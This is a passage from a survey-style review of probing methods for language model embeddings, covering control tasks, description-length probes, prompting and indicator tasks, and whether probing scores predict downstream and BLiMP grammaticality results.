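Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText word vectors, which ignore context, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. BERT gave more information about parts of speech than fastText in only five languages. It was 0.16 bits ahead in English and 0.13 bits behind in Turkish. On dependency labels, BERT led in every language, but by at most 0.55 bits, or 12% of the total uncertainty.

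In theory, a perfect probe could not do worse on BERT than on fastText, because BERT's vectors identify the word and so determine its fastText vector. BERT fell behind because the probes on its vectors were further from perfect than those on fastText's. With a limited number of labelled sentences, even the best of 50 probes can't find all the information in the vectors, so the theoretical result doesn't describe the probes that people can train.

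### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks on grounds partly separate from the theory. In real language, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult. The ideal solution is a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they question why anyone should want that when learning a language involves memorising many words.

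The first of these points matters less than it seems, because Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure memorising, which amounts to building a lookup table. The last point is stronger. A noun's label is partly a fact about that noun, so memorising it is a legitimate way to tag parts of speech. But a memorised label reflects the probe's training data, and a researcher who wants to know what the encoder learned has to separate that from what the probe memorised.

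Hewitt and Liang also disagree with Pimentel and colleagues about what a probe's mistakes reveal. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with a hidden layer often labelled names such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, while the less powerful linear probe did so less often. They guess that the hidden-layer probe detects signs of "plural" and of "proper noun" separately and combines them itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the hidden-layer probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so the linear probe must mislead more often. The two accuracies, 97.3% and 97.2%, are too close to give either side much support.

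The best defence of limited probes is that they measure how easy the information is to extract. An encrypted sentence contains all the information of the original for anyone who can work out the key, but it is a poor representation of tense. An embedding is useful when a modest classifier, or the next layer of the network, can extract the property easily. Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to measure ease of extraction, but they object that nobody had defined it properly. Counting a probe's layers is inadequate because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

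### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that combines how well a probe predicts with how much effort it needs. They treat probing as sending data. Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability *p*, an efficient code needs −log₂ *p* bits for that label. This is almost zero bits when *p* is close to 1, and one bit when *p* is 1/2.

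Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so its training must count towards the cost. The online code does this without sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and the training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks. Alice sends the first block without any prediction, at log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks, encode the third, and carry on until Bob has everything. The total is

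*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1)

where *t*₁ is the size of the first block and *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one.

Take an invented example with 1,000 labels of two kinds, such as "past" and "present", in blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. The first block costs one bit per label for any embedding. After that, embedding A reveals the pattern quickly and embedding B slowly:

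| Labels | A: bits per label | A: cost | B: bits per label | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–500 | 0.3 | 90 | 0.7 | 210 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Total | | 340 | | 500 |

At 0.2 bits per label, the typical probability given to the correct label is 87%. At 0.9 bits it is 54%, barely better than guessing. By the last block the two probes predict equally well, so an ordinary probing experiment with 500 training examples would probably find no difference. Their code lengths still differ, because B needed 500 examples to reach the level that A was close to after 200.

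Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech task and control task of Hewitt and Liang, using the probe with two hidden layers that had been so unselective. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Code length: real | Code length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
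| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With context-free vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, because a random label depends only on the word, which the vector identifies, while the real part of speech sometimes depends on the sentence. Accuracy correctly measures what the probe can recover in the end, although Voita and Titov call it wrong here. Code length also measures the effort of learning, and it is much longer for the random labels because the probe had to learn them word by word.

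Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With context-free vectors, eight of ten probe designs were more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but all ten gave the real labels a shorter code. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

A second method, the variational code, counts the probe's weights directly in the description length and removes units that don't shorten it. It gave similar results. The probes kept between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer for the real labels and between 137 and 481 for the random labels. Voita and Titov point out that Zhang and Bowman had earlier adjusted the same thing by hand by cutting the amount of training data, as had Hewitt and Liang by cutting the size of the probe. Both changes penalise labels that are hard to learn.

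Untrained encoders also do worse when measured by code length. Voita and Titov compared ELMo's first layer with the same layer with random weights, using part of the edge probing suite of Tenney and colleagues. For constituents, the trained layer had an accuracy of 86.4% and a code length of 570,000 bits, while the random layer had an accuracy of 77.6% and a code length of 1,081,000 bits. For parts of speech, the accuracies were only 2.1 points apart, but the random layer's code was about 50% longer.

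Description length still depends on the classifier. Alice and Bob must choose a type of probe, and a pattern that is easy for one type may be hard for another. The result also depends on the size of the dataset. If the invented example continued for another 9,000 labels at 0.2 bits each, the totals would be 2,140 and 2,300 bits, and B's code would be only 7% longer instead of 47%. The code length measures the effort of learning a particular dataset with a particular kind of probe. That is narrower than a general definition of ease of extraction, but it gives Pimentel and colleagues part of what they asked for.

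### Asking the model itself

Another response is to drop the separate classifier. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) turned edge probing tasks into text for GPT-2 to continue. To classify the entity *Disney*, for example, they gave the model a sentence containing the word, a separator and the word itself, then took the most probable label symbol as the answer. Prompts in ordinary words worked badly, so for each task they trained a prefix of up to 200 artificial tokens to steer the model, while keeping the model's own weights frozen.

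They tested the method on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights, where an ideal probe would fail:

| Method | Part of speech: GPT-2 | Part of speech: random copy | Entities: GPT-2 | Entities: random copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 93.8 | 15.9 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 47.9 | 88.4 | 35.9 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 87.8 | 29.8 |
| Most common label | 12.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

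Prompting extracts at least as much as the two probes from the trained model and almost nothing from the random one, so by this test it is the most selective of the three methods. But on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, using the trained model, prompting scored 74.5%, the probe with hidden layers 69.6% and the linear probe 48.8%, so prompting was the least selective.

To find out why, Li and colleagues ran the control task on the random copy as well. Prompting dropped to 7.7%, the probe with hidden layers to 45.7% and the linear probe to 35.8%. Hewitt and Liang intended control tasks to be learnable only by the probe itself, in which case accuracy shouldn't depend so much on which vectors the probe receives. But the control task requires recognising words, which a trained model makes easier. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the embedding, as does the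 score it was meant to correct.

Prompting has problems too. The prefix has trained parameters, so it can learn from the labels. It also changes the model's internal vectors as the text passes through, so the experiment measures what GPT-2 can be made to do rather than what a given embedding contains. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix may score low on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights because those weights prevent it from learning, in which case the low score doesn't prove that a prefix learns little on a trained model.

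### Indicator tasks

In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) advocate tests that require no training, which they call indicator tasks. Most of these compare distances between vectors. Their example uses sets of four words, such as *walked*, *hiked*, *strolling* and *bumped*. *Bumped* is the odd one out in meaning and *strolling* in grammatical form. The test picks the word least similar to the others by cosine similarity, and the choice shows which kind of difference matters more in the embedding.

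An odd-one-out test on BERT's English vectors picked the word with the odd meaning in 77% of 2,000 sets and the word with the odd form in 9%. Yet linear probes on BERT's English vectors predicted properties such as tense and number with an average F1 of 92.8. A trained classifier can easily find grammatical form, even though form has little influence on the distances between words.

Levy and colleagues then tried to delete grammatical form from the vectors in two ways. Method 1 removed one property at a time, updating the vectors after each removal. Method 2 computed all the deletions on the original vectors and applied them together.

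| English vectors | Probe's F1 | Odd form chosen | Odd meaning chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 9.4% | 77.5% |
| After method 1 | 46.4 | 20.2% | 41.1% |
| After method 2 | 64.2 | 3.6% | 88.7% |

Method 1 looks better on the probe, since guessing would give an F1 of 37.5, but Levy and colleagues accept the indicator's result, which puts method 2 ahead. The indicator correctly shows that method 1 did a lot of damage, because the vectors now reflect meaning much less well. But the rise from 9.4% to 20.2% is poor evidence that form became more prominent. Picking one of four words at random would find the odd form 25% of the time, so method 1 may just have made the choices more random. A second score, based on the full ranking of the four words, is better evidence. It stayed at 59.5 after method 1, where guessing gives 50, and fell to 50.0 after method 2.

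Their other case concerns gender stereotypes. After a procedure designed to make linear classifiers fail, a linear probe's accuracy at separating stereotypically male from stereotypically female words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%. But the words' neighbourhoods hardly changed. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. The probe's failure showed only that a flat boundary could no longer separate the two groups.

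Indicator tasks rule out the possibility that a classifier learned the task, but researchers must still choose how to read the vectors, and cosine similarity can miss information that a classifier would find. Levy and colleagues doubt that their test can detect linear separability and keep probes for that purpose. They also concede that there is no simple method for designing an indicator task, and that an absolute score is as hard to interpret as a probe's.

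### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks have become a routine check. Li and colleagues' results show that selectivity also rises when word identity is hard to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in presenting high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

The random-label check works best when the label depends on more than the word. Feng and colleagues used it to test the probes in their study of Llama models with access to context on both sides. The probes learned the random labels from the labelled word's own vector, but did no better than chance with the vectors of the other words in the sentence. The researchers mainly wanted to know what can be learned from those other vectors, so memorising can't explain their results.

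In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models in six languages for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to (*walk* for *walked*). Probes were about 90% to 100% accurate on English inflection, and selectivity across the languages was 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. Lexeme accuracy was also high in the early layers, at 80% to 100% in English, but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations account for most of the lexeme result.

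A simpler explanation is that almost every word form belongs to one lexeme, so predicting the lexeme is already nearly a control task, in which the probe maps each form to a memorised label. Subtracting the control score from the lexeme score therefore leaves little, whatever the embedding contains. When the property is word identity, selectivity subtracts what the researcher wants to measure. This is less of a problem for inflection, because thousands of forms share a label such as "plural".

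Control tasks also need labels that belong to words. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built one for parts of speech in six languages and found positive selectivity in every layer of seven models, except in Igbo. They also probed for the topic of news articles, but a whole text has no word type to attach a random label to. Named entities pose a similar difficulty because they can span several words. For these two tasks, they went back to untrained networks as the baseline. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, extended the definition to short word sequences. When the target was a statistic about two or three words in a row, they gave each distinct sequence its own random value.

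Sometimes the split between training and test data makes a control task unnecessary. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues that control tasks don't apply to its probes because no test word occurs in the training data. Memorising the training words' labels therefore can't help a probe on the test, as was true of the target words in Conneau and colleagues' tasks. A powerful probe could still learn a general rule itself instead of reading the answer from the embedding, but the study's probes were linear.

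A similar point applies to *Where meaning lives* (2026), which uses selectivity as its main measure of how well probes predict psychological properties of words. Its control shuffles the values among 4,000 words. If the test words were not in the probe's training data, no probe can predict their shuffled values, so the control can only detect chance results, not memorisation.

The idea behind control tasks extends beyond word types. Researchers can randomise labels in a way that preserves any suspected shortcut and destroys everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for a question unrelated to grammar. They took internal vectors from a model that was reasoning step by step and inserted them one at a time into runs where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted from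 each vector whether the insertion would produce the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position in the reasoning.

One way to check whether a probe relies on position is to shuffle the real labels among vectors at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between vectors and labels. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had a 0.84 chance of ranking a successful vector above an unsuccessful one with the real labels and a 0.55 chance with the shuffled ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Position therefore explains only a small part of the probe's success. A control that assigns each word a random label would not have detected reliance on position.

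## Do probing scores rank encoders consistently and predict other results?

An encoder's rank on a probing task can change with the classifier and the amount of training data, and English rankings carry over poorly to some other languages. Several studies have found correlations between probing scores and downstream scores, but which tasks correlate depends on the encoders being compared. In the most direct test so far, syntax probe scores did not predict how well language models handle grammar.

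### Rankings that change with the classifier

Before ranking encoders, a researcher has to choose a classifier and a number of training examples. Neither choice changes the embeddings, so ideally neither would change the ranking. Eger and colleagues tested whether either choice affects the ranking of seven sentence encoders. Three combine word vectors without further training: one averages them, one joins the average to the largest and smallest values in each coordinate, and one passes them through an LSTM with random weights. The other four are InferSent, QuickThought (a variant of skip-thought), LASER (from a multilingual translation system) and averaged BERT vectors.

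They used nine English tasks. Six came from Conneau and colleagues: sentence length, word content, bigram shift, tree depth, top constituents and subject number. In the other three, a classifier predicts whether a sentence contains a passive, whether its subject and verb agree, and how far apart the subject and verb are. For each task, they trained four types of classifier: logistic regression, a small neural network, naive Bayes and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote). They trained each type on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, which gave 24 settings per task.

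To compare two settings, they correlated the seven encoders' scores in one with those in the other on each of the nine tasks, then averaged the correlations. They counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2. With only seven encoders, this rule turns any Pearson correlation below about 0.55 into a zero, so the averages somewhat understate how well the settings agree.

| Classifiers compared | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
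|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and neural network | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Neural network and random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Neural network and naive Bayes | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Naive Bayes ranks encoders least like the other classifiers, possibly because it treats each number in the embedding as independent evidence, which is a poor assumption for embeddings. But even logistic regression and the neural network, the two classifiers that SentEval offers, can produce considerably different rankings.

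Eger and colleagues then looked for the settings that best represent the majority. For each task, they found the ranking of encoders with the most support across all 24 settings. A setting's score on a task is the rank correlation between its ranking and this one, or zero if the correlation is below 0.75. With seven encoders, moving one down three places gives a correlation of 0.79, and moving it down four places gives 0.64, which is too low to count. A setting's total score over the nine tasks can be at most 9.

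Logistic regression with 10,000 examples scored highest, at 7.6, so it matched the majority on at least eight tasks. Logistic regression with 20,000 examples scored 7.3, the random forest with 100,000 scored 7.2, and the neural network scored about 7.0 with 10,000 to 30,000. When training sizes were compared within each classifier, 2,000 examples and SentEval's default of 100,000 were the least stable.

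Eger and colleagues don't explain why these settings are the most stable, but part of the reason is that settings score higher on their measure when they resemble the others. Logistic regression and the neural network usually agree, and together they make up half of the settings, so they pull the majority ranking towards their own. Sizes of 10,000 and 20,000 are in the middle of the range, while 100,000 is at one end, more than three times the next largest size. If the study had tested sizes from 30,000 to 500,000, then 100,000 might have looked stable. A probe with 100,000 examples may also find information that the smaller ones miss. Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking their region of stability for a "region of truth".

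Class balance also matters. When one label was five or ten times as common as the other, the encoders' scores on bigram shift and agreement still correlated at about 0.6 to 0.8 with their scores on balanced data. On subject number and the passive, the correlation was typically zero.

### From English to other languages

Eger and colleagues then used logistic regression and roughly 10,000 examples to probe the same types of encoder in Turkish, Russian and Georgian. All three languages express much more grammar through word endings than English does. They lacked good parsers, so they took labels from existing annotated collections and dropped some tasks, leaving seven for Turkish and Russian and five for Georgian. They also reduced the word content task from 1,000 target words to 30.

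On most tasks, the ranking of encoders in English poorly predicted their ranking in the other languages. Many correlations with English were zero, and for subject–verb agreement the correlation between English and Turkish was negative. Only bigram shift gave positive correlations for every pair of languages. The relative difficulty of the tasks for a given encoder carried over just as poorly. The three other languages resembled one another more than any of them resembled English, which Eger and colleagues attribute to English's fixed word order and limited inflection.

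The weak transfer to Turkish on three of the tasks may have little to do with the language, because the datasets also differed. In the Turkish data, one label was five times as common as the other for subject number and six times as common for the passive. In English, these were the two tasks where imbalance alone removed the correlation. The Turkish task on subject–verb distance had only 1,642 examples, fewer than the smallest training size in the English experiments. The agreement task, with 10,000 balanced examples, is better evidence of how well the results transfer.

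By contrast, a 2019 study by Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska found that probing results for English and Polish mostly agreed. They took their sentences from a parallel corpus, in which each Polish sentence has an English translation, and used 75,000 training examples in both languages. They also dropped bigram shift, because word order matters less in Polish, and added tasks on voice and sentence type. Eger and colleagues find their own result more plausible, since a good encoder should store whatever matters in a particular language. That argument is weak because Polish is richly inflected, like Russian, so inflection can't easily explain why only one study found agreement. The Polish study also controlled the text and the size of the data better, and its result suggests that at least some of the disagreement between languages comes from the datasets.

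LINSPECTOR, a 2019 multilingual collection by Şahin and colleagues, probes single words instead of sentences. It has 15 tasks, with 10,000 examples per task and language, and the final experiments covered Finnish, German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish. In languages that build words from long chains of endings, such as Turkish and Finnish, scores on several tasks correlated positively with downstream scores. Eger and colleagues found little systematic correlation of this kind for sentence embeddings. Both findings can hold, because a word vector in a language like Turkish has to represent the endings directly, while a sentence vector can lose them among everything else in the sentence.

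### What goes with downstream success

Conneau and colleagues scored more than 40 sets of embeddings on their ten probing tasks and on SentEval's downstream tasks. They calculated the rank correlation for each pair of tasks and disregarded correlations that weren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs.

Word content correlated positively with every downstream task. Coordination inversion and semantic odd man out had the next largest number of positive correlations. Sentence length correlated negatively with most downstream tasks. Top constituents and the two number tasks correlated negatively with several similarity and sentiment tests.

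Conneau and colleagues conclude that the downstream tasks didn't require much abstract knowledge, at least from the models of the time, and that knowing which words a sentence contains helps a lot. This finding is as much about the benchmarks as the encoders. Averaged word vectors do well on SICK's entailment task, which fits this conclusion.

The negative correlations also reflect what the tasks require. SICK's relatedness test deliberately includes pairs in which one sentence is active and the other passive. The two have different constituents but the same meaning, so an encoder does better if it ignores some of the syntax and keeps them close together. Sentiment analysis also rarely depends on whether the object is singular or plural.

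Conneau and colleagues suggest that encoders which discard sentence length, a superficial property, have more room for useful information. The choice of encoders offers a simpler explanation. Six of them were trained either to reproduce their input or to write out its parse tree, and all six score above 93% on sentence length and below 24% on word content. If these six also do badly downstream, as one parse-tree encoder did on sentence similarity, they alone would lower the correlation between sentence length scores and downstream results, and raise the correlation for word content.

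*Vec2Sent* (Kerscher and Eger, 2020), a later study with other encoders, supports this suspicion. It compared nine encoders on 14 of SentEval's downstream tasks. Of the ten probing tasks, word content was the worst predictor of downstream scores, with a correlation that averaged 0.23 and was slightly negative for one task. Plain averages of word vectors preserve words very well but were among the weaker encoders downstream. The best encoder was SBERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned on entailment. Its embeddings seem to preserve a sentence's meaning better than its exact words.

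Kerscher and Eger proposed a different kind of probe, a network trained to reconstruct a sentence from its embedding. Given an average of word vectors, the network recovered nearly all the words of one test sentence but swapped its two halves and dropped a *not*. The share of sentences it reproduced exactly had an average correlation of 0.59 with downstream scores. Among the sentences for which it found all the right words, the share it also put in the right order correlated more strongly, at 0.69. So for these nine encoders, word order predicted downstream success better than word identity did. But nine is a small sample, and removing SBERT alone changed which measure predicted best.

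Eger and colleagues add a third set of results, with three downstream tasks: recognising arguments for or against a position, sentiment analysis, and question classification. Here, sentence length had some positive correlations with downstream scores in English and negative ones in Georgian. Subject–verb agreement, which SentEval doesn't include, was the most consistent predictor, correlating positively in 7 of 12 combinations of language and task. It correlated with sentiment and question classification in every language except English.

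These studies support the claim that, within a given collection of encoders, some probing scores correlate with downstream scores. Adding a few unusual encoders can change which probing scores do. The studies don't support a general rule that embeddings encoding a particular property well also perform well downstream.

### Leaderboards and fine-tuned models

Waldis and colleagues compared the Holmes rankings of large language models with those of OpenLLM, a leaderboard that scores models' answers to prompts about knowledge, mathematics and other subjects. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half. τ was between 0.55 and 0.58 for syntax, semantics and discourse, 0.65 for morphology, and 0.78 for reasoning. Without ties, 0.78 means that the two rankings put 89% of pairs in the same order, and 0.55 means 78%.

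The high correlation for reasoning makes sense because OpenLLM includes reasoning problems. Discourse also correlates moderately, though solving school mathematics requires little knowledge of rhetorical structure. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, which would produce a correlation even if no linguistic property affected the answers. The five types of phenomenon in Holmes correlate with each other at 0.55 on average, about as strongly as syntax correlates with OpenLLM.

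Probing scores may also help predict how well a model will perform after fine-tuning. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tested this on 25 models and six GLUE tasks. They started with five pretrained models, including RoBERTa and ALBERT, and made 20 damaged versions by training four of them further on scrambled text. They ran seven SentEval probing tasks on each of the 12 layers, which gave 84 scores per model, and used linear regression to predict fine-tuned accuracy from some of these scores.

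A regression with many inputs and few models can fit well by luck, so they compared its typical error with that of a regression on random numbers:

error reduction = (error with random numbers − error with probing scores) / error with random numbers

The reduction ranged from 42% for RTE to 81% for QNLI with the best three of the 84 scores. Probing also took much less computing time, at 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 CPU hours, compared with about 30 GPU hours for fine-tuning on the six tasks.

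These reductions are probably too optimistic, because Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 ways of choosing three scores out of 84 on the same 25 models. A fair baseline would choose its best three from equally many sets of random numbers. Their second experiment used 400 probing examples per class instead of 1,200. The average reduction was similar, but only 2 of the 18 scores chosen for the six tasks were the same as before. So the probing scores as a group may well carry a signal, but there is no good evidence that any particular three do.

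Without the search, the results were more mixed. Using the scores from all 12 layers on a single probing task as inputs reduced the error by about 40% on average. Subject number scores cut the error by 79% for CoLA, GLUE's acceptability task, but did worse than random numbers for RTE, an entailment task.

A model's current accuracy also does not reliably predict the effects of further training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two checkpoints of the OLMo language model that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems and trained them in the same way, with rewards for correct answers. The best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. They propose using a model's response to training as a probe. Their work concerns arithmetic rather than grammar.

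### BLiMP and the probability of a sentence

Downstream tasks mix many abilities, so they are a poor test of whether syntax probes predict anything about syntax. A better test looks at grammatical behaviour directly. BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs that two of the grammaticality studies used, was designed for this. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, wrote templates for 67 contrasts in English grammar and generated 1,000 pairs for each. They group the contrasts into 12 phenomena, including these four:

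| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Agreement of reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Words that need a negation | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
| Limits on forming questions | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |

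BLiMP needs no probe and no training labels. A left-to-right language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the log-probability of a sentence *S* is the sum over its words:

log *P*(*S*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher value, so guessing scores 50%. The value is a sum that every extra word lowers, and rare words lower it more. The two sentences in a pair therefore have the same length, apart from a few multi-word entries in the vocabulary, and differ in at most one vocabulary item.

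To check the labels, 20 people judged five pairs from each contrast. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. A simple model that counts sequences of up to five words gets 61.2%, so nearby words are enough to get some of the answers right. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for often producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the first criticism. Their example, "Sam ran around some glaciers", has an odd meaning, but both sentences in the pair are equally odd, so the oddness can't explain a difference in probability. The lack of variety is harder to answer, because a model that succeeds on 1,000 similar sentences may not succeed on sentences with a different structure.

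The lowest correlation that Waldis and colleagues report also involves BLiMP. They compared probing scores on its tasks with results from HELM, a broad benchmark for language models, and found a τ of 0.05, or practically no relationship. They conclude that prompting can't replace probing. But most of the HELM results they used were below chance, which suggests that the models struggled with the test's format. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, describes a BLiMP test that compares log-probabilities per token, a method that Waldis and colleagues mention only as a workaround. Their result therefore gives little evidence about whether probing scores predict the probabilities that models assign to sentences.

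### Syntax probes against minimal pairs

Agarwal and colleagues tested that directly. Their 32 models had up to 8 billion parameters and included 21 left-to-right models, such as GPT-2 and Llama. On each, they trained three probes to recover parse trees from sentences in the Penn Treebank:

- **The structural probe** of Hewitt and Manning, which predicts the tree distance between words.
- **An orthogonal structural probe**, which does the same but may only rotate the vectors and then stretch or shrink each coordinate.
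- **A head-word probe**, which picks the head of each word from the other words in the sentence. It has to get the direction of each edge right as well.

They chose the best layer by its score on the treebank and applied the probe to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP. The score is the share of correct edges in the predicted trees. They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

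If models with more recoverable syntax handle grammar better, the slope β₁ should be clearly positive.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model scoring 10 points higher on the structural probe should score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The adjusted R² is the share of the variation between models that the line explains, with a correction that can take it below zero. Each of the three probes explains less than 5%, and none of the slopes differs significantly from zero.

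Even a positive slope could have reflected better vectors in general, which might help a model on both measures. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe unrelated to parse trees, which predicts the distance between the context-free GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. Adding its score to the regression made little difference for the two structural probes. For the head-word probe, it improved the fit significantly, but the two scores together explained only about 9% of the variation.

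The average over all of BLiMP could hide a relationship in some areas of grammar. When Agarwal and colleagues analysed 13 phenomena separately, the only significant result for the syntax probes was on reflexive pronouns such as *themselves*, and it held for both structural probes. They treat even this result with caution, because the control probe, which was trained on word similarity, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, as in "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "Aaron broken the unicycle". If an unrelated probe can predict one phenomenon, a single success for a syntax probe is weak evidence. For subject–verb agreement, where the link to syntax should be obvious, the slope was slightly negative and not significant.

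One might object that most edges in a tree are irrelevant to a given pair. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the model has to link *aggravate* to *prints*, not *vase*, and it doesn't matter whether the probe attaches *every* correctly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore picked four difficult BLiMP datasets, two on agreement and two on questions, and identified the critical edge in each sentence. They then checked whether the probe found this edge in the sentences the model got right.

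In three of the four datasets, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. For comparison, suppose that the probe finds the edge in a share *a* of the sentences, and the model independently gets a share *b* of the pairs right. They would match by chance in

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

of the cases. This is 50% if either share is one half, and 58% if both are 70%. So a match rate of 40% to 60% is roughly what two unrelated outcomes would produce, unless both success rates are very high or very low.

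The quality of the whole tree also didn't help predict which pairs an individual model got right. Only 8 of the 67 datasets had at least five models, out of 32, whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong.

### What a missing correlation can mean

The probe may be too weak, since a small parser has recovered more syntax than a structural probe from the same vectors. Errors in the probe add noise to the scores, which can hide a real relationship. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this risk by using three probes with different training objectives, but all three are linear and were trained on newspaper text. If models store the relevant syntax in a non-linear form, all three could miss it.

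The range of scores may also be too narrow. Suppose that probing scores and grammar scores have a correlation of 0.6 across all sorts of models, and that a study includes only models whose probing scores vary half as much. If the underlying relationship is the same, the expected correlation is

0.6 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.6² + 0.6² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.35

The studies may disagree partly because some compared models that differed more in quality. Zhu and colleagues deliberately damaged most of their models, and Conneau and colleagues included untrained encoders, so their scores varied widely. Agarwal and colleagues compared finished models, most of which do well on BLiMP. A probing score might therefore separate a broken model from a working one but fail to rank two good ones.

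With only 32 models, a correlation has to reach 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level, and the correlation for the structural probe is about 0.28. The published slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, 10 more points on the probe would go with 3 more points on BLiMP. The data therefore rule out a strong relationship between the two scores in models like these, but not a modest one. The slope for the head-word probe is almost exactly zero, which gives less reason to expect even a modest relationship.

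The critical-edge results are harder to attribute to a narrow range or a small sample, because they compare hundreds of sentences within each model. The probe may be weak, or the vectors may contain the information without the model using it to choose between the two sentences. The model might instead rely on cues that need no parse tree, such as how often two words occur together. Correlations can't show which explanation is right. That requires an experiment that removes or changes the information and checks whether the model's output changes.

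## Does a model use the information that a probe finds?

Three claims about a probing result are easy to confuse. Tense, for example, is *decodable* if some classifier can predict it from the embedding, and *easy to decode* if a simple classifier can. The model *uses* tense if changing that information in the embedding would change the model's output.

Showing that a property can be decoded from an embedding is weaker than showing that the model uses it. Measures such as description length test how easy a property is to decode, but they can't show use because they don't involve the model's output. The weak correlation between syntax probes and BLiMP scores can't show use either, because it comes from comparing finished models. To test for use, researchers have trained models that didn't need a given property, and they have changed embeddings to see whether the output changes.

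### Encoders that had no need for tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders on an NLI task in which a given property could not help, then probed the encoders for that property. They kept only the 69,652 MultiNLI training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is the same in every pair, so it can't help distinguish entailment from contradiction. They made two more subsets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large random samples of MultiNLI.

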